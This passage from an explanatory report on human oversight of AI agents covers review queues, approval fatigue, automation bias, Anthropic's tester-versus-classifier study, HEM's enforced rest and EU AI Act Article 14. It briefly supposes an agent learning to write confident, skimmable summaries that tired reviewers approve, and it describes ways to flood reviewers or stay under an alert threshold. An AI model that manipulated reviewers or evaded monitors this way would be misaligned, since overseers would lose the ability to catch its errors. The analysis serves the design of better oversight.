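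Supervision can also be the largest running cost. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) puts it at 70% to 75% of the variable costs of a bank's customer-service agent, which is the figure Pan quoted. This excludes fixed costs such as infrastructure, and McKinsey does not publish the data behind it. In customer onboarding, McKinsey expects specialists to review 10% to 20% of runs.

The model's processing accounts for only 20% to 25% of the variable costs, so halving its price would cut those costs by 10% to 12.5%. Halving the number of reviews would cut them by 35% to 37.5%, if each remaining review took no longer than before. McKinsey therefore advises companies to redesign workflows so that fewer cases need a person and reviews are simpler.

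However, a large share does not mean that a bank reviews too much, because the share rises whenever processing gets cheaper, even if people do the same work. In McKinsey's illustration of opening an account, two to four teams oversee five to seven agents, and the total cost per customer still falls from about $50–150 to about $10–30.

### Ways to shorten the wait

| Remedy | Effect on the queue | Main cost |
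|---|---|---|
| Sort by stakes and deadline | The same work in a different order | Less urgent requests wait longer |
| Group related questions | Fewer decisions | One mistake affects the whole group |
| Ask before work starts | Fewer interruptions, but often more questions | The person answers some questions for nothing |
| Add reviewers | More answers an hour | Wages, including for idle time |
| Limit each requester | Fewer requests | Some genuine requests have to wait |

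Some sorting can happen before anything reaches the queue. AWS recommends three tiers based on an action's impact and reversibility, much like SAFR's "auto-execute", "observe" and "escalate". An automated filter then removes actions that break policy, so people see only the doubtful ones. Somebody has to keep the tiers up to date, and a badly defined tier lets a harmful action through without review.

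Answering urgent requests first makes the others wait longer. Suppose 27 requests arrive an hour and a third are urgent. If the manager always takes the urgent ones first, they wait about 5 minutes on average for an answer instead of 20, and the others wait about 28. The overall average stays at 20. The shop should set the priority from the amount and the deadline in its own records, since customers soon learn to write "urgent".

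When the queue is overloaded, deadlines alone are a poor guide to which request to answer first. A manager who always takes the request closest to expiry may answer each one just too late. He should let the safe default apply to requests he can no longer answer in time and answer the ones he still can. SFCTA reports that after the power cut, Waymo told the city's supervisors it had created a triage-type system for its operational problems.

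Grouping similar requests reduces the work of deciding them. If a carrier loses a lorry with 40 orders on it, the manager would need 80 minutes to decide on the refunds separately, but might need only ten to read and approve a single list. The list should cover only orders with the same relevant facts, and he should be able to remove any order from it, because a mistaken approval would cost the shop 40 payments. Grouping also delays the first requests to arrive, since they wait for the others.

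HEM includes two narrower kinds of grouping. Sato allows only one open question per record. If a monitored value crosses its threshold while a question about the same order is waiting, the software adds the new facts to that question and sends the reviewer the updated version. If one session asks for review five times in ten minutes because the agent's actions departed from its declared plan, the software combines the rest of those requests into a single review. Neither rule would combine questions about 40 orders that share a cause, so the shop has to build that itself.

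Asking before work starts is most useful when the person will soon leave. A programmer who wants an agent to work overnight can approve the foreseeable steps in the evening, when answering takes seconds, so that the agent doesn't stall at 2 AM. But if a question takes two minutes to answer and matters in only one job out of ten, asking it before all ten jobs takes 20 minutes instead of two. Trinh and colleagues also found that many gaps appear only during the work, so early questions cannot replace later ones.

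Adding reviewers can shorten the wait considerably. With 29 requests an hour, a second reviewer who shares the queue cuts the mean time to an answer from 60 minutes to under three, but the shop pays for two people who are each busy less than half the time. If each had a separate queue, the mean would be nearly four minutes, because one could be idle while requests waited for the other. Waymo's assistants likewise return to a general pool after each exchange.

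New reviewers also need the authority and knowledge to decide. Half of Waymo's remote assistants work abroad and need only a local driving licence. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey criticises this because traffic rules differ between countries. A shop that brings in temporary staff for a busy week has to decide whether they may approve €640. The shop also has to notice in time that it needs extra staff. AWS advises companies to monitor the length of the queue, and Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. An alert on the number of incoming requests gives more warning than one on waiting time, which may look normal until the queue is nearly full.

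Limiting how often each requester can ask questions helps protect the queue from flooding. In HEM, an open question freezes changes to the record, so an attacker who can raise questions can also block legitimate work. Sato therefore requires a limit on how often one agent session may call for a person. He also describes an attacker who sends many trivial requests to tire the reviewer. HEM makes a tired reviewer rest, which delays the approvals that matter. If more than 40% of the requests behind the apparent tiredness came from one session in the last 15 minutes, the software raises an alert instead of imposing the rest. An attacker with three sessions could send a third of the requests from each and stay below the 40% threshold.

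A limit on requests from the agent's session can also hold back honest customers. If one session serves many people, a lost lorry produces the same burst of requests as an attack. The shop should instead count requests by customer account, and add a customer's further messages to her open request rather than reject them. A customer who writes ten times about one desk then takes up one place in the queue, and the manager can still read all ten messages.

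## Whether the person who is asked really decides

A shop manager can clear a queue of refund requests by approving every request without reading it. Nobody waits long, and the shop's records show that a person authorised every refund. But the requests go to him so that he can catch refunds the shop should not make, and he catches none of them.

### What counts as a real decision

A reviewer makes a real decision if he understands the question, could answer otherwise, and has the time and authority to do so. A manager who reads "Approve refund?" and assumes it is for €64 doesn't understand the question. A deputy who may approve no more than €500 lacks the authority to approve a larger refund, and a manager with ten minutes for 40 requests doesn't have enough time.

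The person who is asked needs a usable way to say no. Suppose an agent asks an employee to approve a refund for a desk that hasn't shipped. If head office criticises him for every refund he holds up, a "decline" button doesn't give him a usable way to refuse. His answer must also depend on what the request contains. If he would have approved the refund even after the desk had shipped, his approval adds nothing to the agent's own judgement.

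An approval given without thought leaves the same log entry as a careful one. To tell them apart, the shop has to see how the person approving requests answers those he should decline.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention as approvals accumulate. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without enough scrutiny, and it can affect even the first request of the day. Rest may reduce approval fatigue, but it won't stop a reviewer from trusting the agent too much.

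*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two errors that automation bias produces. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as when a manager approves the agent's recommendation to refund a desk that has shipped. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the machine did not flag. The manager makes this error if the agent doesn't mention a payment dispute and he doesn't think to check for one.

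Fatigue and bias can also occur together. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that automation bias gets worse as people have more to think about. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, how closely software practitioners watched an agent depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, how much time they had and how tired they were.

Skill may also fade over months. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing automated systems erodes the skills oversight requires. They build on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators get less practice as machines do more, and so are least prepared when they have to step in. A manager who hasn't handled a refund himself for a year may no longer recognise an odd one. This risk is plausible but unmeasured, since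 much of the evidence on AI agents comes from self-reports and studies of other tasks, such as essay writing.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct test of whether people notice a dangerous request among ordinary ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

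The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, the model that screens actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, so we can calculate how many commands both blocked, only one blocked, or neither blocked.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
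| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring every command to pass both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. A person who clicks through prompts is therefore a weak backup for a good automated check.

Early in a session, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they blocked about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the result, because the testers missed about 83% even near the start. People who approve without reading also get through prompts faster, so they may be overrepresented among those who saw 50 or more, which could also contribute to the decline. Anthropic does not report how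 many testers were in each group or whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

### How far the result carries

The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own code or data was at risk. Programmers might read more carefully when their own files are at risk. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than they would be at work.

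A lack of personal stake can't be the whole explanation. The volunteers in the approval-screen study by Hossain and colleagues had nothing at stake either, but they blocked far more of the unsafe requests, even with the barest screen. Unsafe requests were common in that study and reviewing was the volunteers' whole task, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous prompt during other work. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but rarity and divided attention are likely candidates. Like the testers, the shop's manager sees few bad requests and has other work to do.

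Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it published the result to support making auto mode the default. Its account doesn't include the commands or the number of harmless ones that the testers and the classifier blocked. That number matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The classifier's low rate of false alarms, reported earlier, was measured on a different set of actions.

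The gap is too large to dismiss easily. With 1,053 testers, sampling error puts the human rate between about 12% and 16%. But the test measured only whether people spot danger, so it doesn't apply to decisions that are theirs to make, such as whether to make an exception for a loyal customer.

### Why people reject plans more often than commands

In ordinary use of Claude Code, users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely. Plans arrive only occasionally and each covers many actions, so people may give better answers when they are asked fewer, weightier questions.

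There are other explanations, and several may be true at once:

- Plans may simply need changing more often. A plan is a draft, and a user may reject it because she prefers another approach, whereas most commands are routine steps in work she has already requested.
- Rejecting a plan costs less, because the agent has not started the work.
- Plans are easier to understand. A user can read "replace the login page" and disagree, but may not be able to tell what a long command does.
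- People who ask for plans may be more careful to begin with.

Some evidence suggests that approval prompts are hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let every action run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. People may read such a prompt carefully and still not understand what they are approving. The reports can't show how common this is, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

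A rejection rate also doesn't show whether people reject the right things. If only one command in 100 deserved refusal, users could reject 3% of commands and still approve every bad one. People who read an agent's plan carefully may also check its later actions less closely. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

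The contrast is therefore consistent with the case for asking fewer questions but doesn't prove it. If bad requests are easy to miss because they are rare, the shop should stop asking the manager about requests that almost always deserve a yes. Suppose two requests in 100 are bad. If a rule settles 80 of the harmless ones, the manager sees two bad requests in 20. He has less to read and more reason to expect a problem. Cutting requests at random would leave the share of bad ones at 2%.

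*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, because people can't approve every step of a long task. It suggests relaxing the requirements as an agent proves reliable. An organization that does so shouldn't treat a high approval rate as proof of reliability, since inattentive reviewers approve almost everything. Mitchell and colleagues describe a worse version of this mistake, in which developers train an agent on people's approvals. The agent could then learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people accept.

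### How common automation bias is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but notes that how strong and persistent the bias is appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the outcome. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, an opinion column in The Straits Times, describes an experiment at Volvo in which almost 30% of people let a partly self-driving car crash into an object on the road.

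Other results are less alarming. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers unfamiliar tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that matched their jobs. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found people under-relied on AI more often than they over-relied on it.

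On this evidence, the shop's manager would probably do better than Anthropic's testers on refunds he knows well. Mitchell and colleagues say that experts also over-rely on AI, especially just outside their own field, so he may be less reliable on unfamiliar refunds, such as one involving foreign tax. He could also decline good refunds because he distrusts the agent. A shop that counts only wrongful payments would miss these mistakes, so it should review a sample of his refusals too.

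### Remedies for inattention

Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty ways to support reviewers. They did not test these methods, though some draw on earlier experiments. The table gives the evidence for the main remedies discussed here.

| Remedy | In the shop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decide first, then see the advice | The manager answers from the evidence before the agent's recommendation appears | Experiments found that it reduces over-reliance |
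| Show consequences clearly | The screen combines this refund with earlier ones on the order | Hossain and colleagues found fewer unsafe approvals with fuller information, but no clear gain from rearranging it |
| State reasons before approving | He writes what his approval rests on | Proposed, not tested by Mitchell and colleagues |
| Planted test cases | He sometimes receives a refund that he should decline | Anthropic's study used one to measure attention, not to improve it |
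| Breaks and rotation | He stops after an hour or swaps with a colleague | Proposed, not tested by Mitchell and colleagues |

Asking people to decide before they see a machine's advice is a "cognitive forcing function", a deliberate obstacle that makes them think. *Trusting the Tool* cites it among the measures that reduce over-reliance. This measure works only if the reviewer can judge the evidence alone. It can't help with a bare approval prompt, because the question "delete this folder?" already reveals the action the agent proposes. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI, so a company that judges its system by user satisfaction may remove the obstacle.

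A related idea is to have the manager state his reasons at important moments. The software would show a question such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" He might write "the desk is still in the warehouse", which would prompt him to check that it is. But if he gets 24 requests an hour and already spends two minutes on each, another half-minute per request would fill the hour. He may also start pasting the same sentence every time. The shop should therefore ask for reasons only on large or irreversible payments.

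A planted test case, which Mitchell and colleagues call a canary, shows whether a reviewer would say no. The shop could send the manager an invented refund request for an order that has already been delivered, with the payment disconnected so that no money is paid out if he approves it. The shop needs several such cases before it draws conclusions. A manager who catches half of them has a 3% chance of catching five in a row, but one who catches three-quarters has a 24% chance. A perfect score on five tests is therefore stronger evidence against serious inattention than against occasional lapses. A manager who knows about the tests may also read more carefully, though this effect needs to be tested separately.

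The shop can also watch for indirect signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or a reviewer who no longer asks for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers may also adjust to the measure. If the software flags quick approvals, the manager can open a request, wait, and then approve it without reading it.

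*Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) points out that many remedies depend on people noticing their own limits. A tired reviewer has trouble doing that. Breaks, planted cases and later audits don't require it, nor does a rule that the reviewer must not benefit from the approval. For the shop, that rule means a manager whose bonus depends on low refund costs shouldn't be the only person who can approve refunds.

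### HEM's enforced rest

HEM, the draft protocol by Sato, goes further and makes a reviewer stop when his approvals suggest fatigue. In Sato's example, a procurement agent sends 47 requests in 90 minutes. By the 40th approval, the reviewer's time per decision has fallen from 45 seconds to under three. The software warns him and refuses further approvals from him for 30 minutes, the default rest, which an organisation can set anywhere from ten minutes to a day. Afterwards, the software shows him the waiting requests again, so that he can't approve them in advance during the rest.

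The rule depends on a "human readiness score" between 0 and 1, which the software computes from five components.

| Component | Weight | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.25 | Answers approach three seconds each |
| Variety | 0.20 | The same answer up to ten times in a row |
| Reasons | 0.20 | Recommended written reasons are missing |
| Session length | 0.20 | The session nears its maximum length |
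| Emotional signals | 0.15 | Erratic response times, negative wording or a report of strain |

The rest period begins if the score falls below 0.40 and at least one other sign appears, such as three approvals in a row that each took less than ten seconds.

With these defaults, the rule can miss obvious rubber-stamping. Suppose that an hour into an eight-hour session, the manager approves ten refunds in a row, each in two seconds. He scores zero for speed and variety. He gets 0.20 for reasons, since ordinary approvals don't require them, another 0.20 because it is early in the session, and 0.15 because he shows no sign of strain. His total is 0.55, too high to trigger a rest and just high enough to avoid a logged warning. If he continued, his score would not fall below 0.40 until about six and a half hours into the session. The shop could catch him earlier by raising the threshold to 0.60,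 the highest Sato allows.

The rule can also stop a reviewer who is doing well, since ten similar refunds with clear evidence may need only a few seconds each. The score doesn't measure whether his answers were right, and it doesn't detect a manager who reads slowly and trusts everything the agent writes. Sato supports the rule with an example and a discussion of possible attacks, not with a trial.

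A shop with one manager can't use the rule as written, because HEM requires a second person who can take over during the rest. A less disruptive response would be to send the manager a planted case when his approvals speed up. He can continue if he catches it, but missing it would give the shop better grounds for making him rest than his speed alone.

### What Article 14 requires and when it applies

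The human oversight rules in the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, cover "high-risk" systems, a legal category that depends on what a system is for and how a company uses it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that decided which customers could buy on credit might be.

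Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the people responsible for oversight must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
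- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

These duties cover much of what makes a decision real, namely understanding the question and being able to answer otherwise. Authority is covered by a separate duty. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither provision mentions time, although "support" could reasonably include enough of it. Naming a manager on an organisation chart would not show that he can do the task.

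The duty on automation bias requires only that reviewers can stay aware of the tendency, not that they overcome it, and people may trust machines even after a warning. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and also discusses how hard the awareness duty is to enforce. A provider can put a warning in the manual, but the deployer decides how many requests each reviewer gets. Sato claims too much in presenting HEM's enforced rest as an implementation of a requirement that reviewers not over-rely on AI, because the law requires only awareness, which a rest might support but doesn't guarantee.

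The European Union's 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems with the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of the product laws listed in Annex I. In general, a system already on the market by the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

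### Whether the reviewer only takes the blame

Some critics object that asking a person mainly gives the organisation somebody to blame. In 2019, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called the position of such a person a "moral crumple zone". In her analogy, a person near an automated system absorbs the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails, even if that person had little control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

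*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to the human driver in an Uber self-driving car that crashed, the pilots of Air France flight 447 and the operators at Chernobyl. It also describes a case where a medical chatbot recommends drugs that shouldn't be taken together, and the nurse who was supposed to catch the mistake is blamed.

The shop could do the same. If it sends the manager more requests than he can read, he may approve a fraudulent refund. The log would show that he signed the approval, but not who set his workload, wrote the agent's summary or decided not to hire a second reviewer. Better records of approvals would make him easier to blame without giving him any more control.

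One reply is that the shop should not call an approval a human decision unless the conditions for a real decision are met. If the shop can't give the manager time to review refunds below €300, it should let the agent pay them under a written rule and accept responsibility for that rule. A bad refund may lose the same amount of money, but whoever chose the rule is responsible for the loss.

Another reply is that removing the person doesn't make responsibility clearer. If the agent simply refuses the €640 refund, the customer has nobody who can reconsider it, and the shop can blame the software. A manager who can change the outcome protects both the customer and the shop, which is a good reason to keep him, but only if he has that power in practice. The Straits Times column warns that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than a clear absence of it, because people who believe someone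 is watching may relax other safeguards.

People may not hold a system's designers more responsible when the system limits the reviewer's choices. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated drone through ten critical situations. The study tested decision support that restricted which of six possible actions they could choose. The restriction did not change how responsible participants thought the AI and its developer were. The study measured opinions in a simulation, not legal liability, but it suggests that a company can't rely on people to notice when a system has narrowed the reviewer's choices.

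The shop can make a fair judgement easier by recording, with each answer, what the screen showed, how many requests were waiting, how long the manager had and whether he had asked for help. HEM records his readiness score with every approval, which might show that he was exhausted when he approved the fraudulent refund. But Sato forbids the software to show him the score directly, so his employer could hold evidence about his state that he has never seen. The manager should be able to see and keep his own record, and to close his queue when he can no longer read what is in it.
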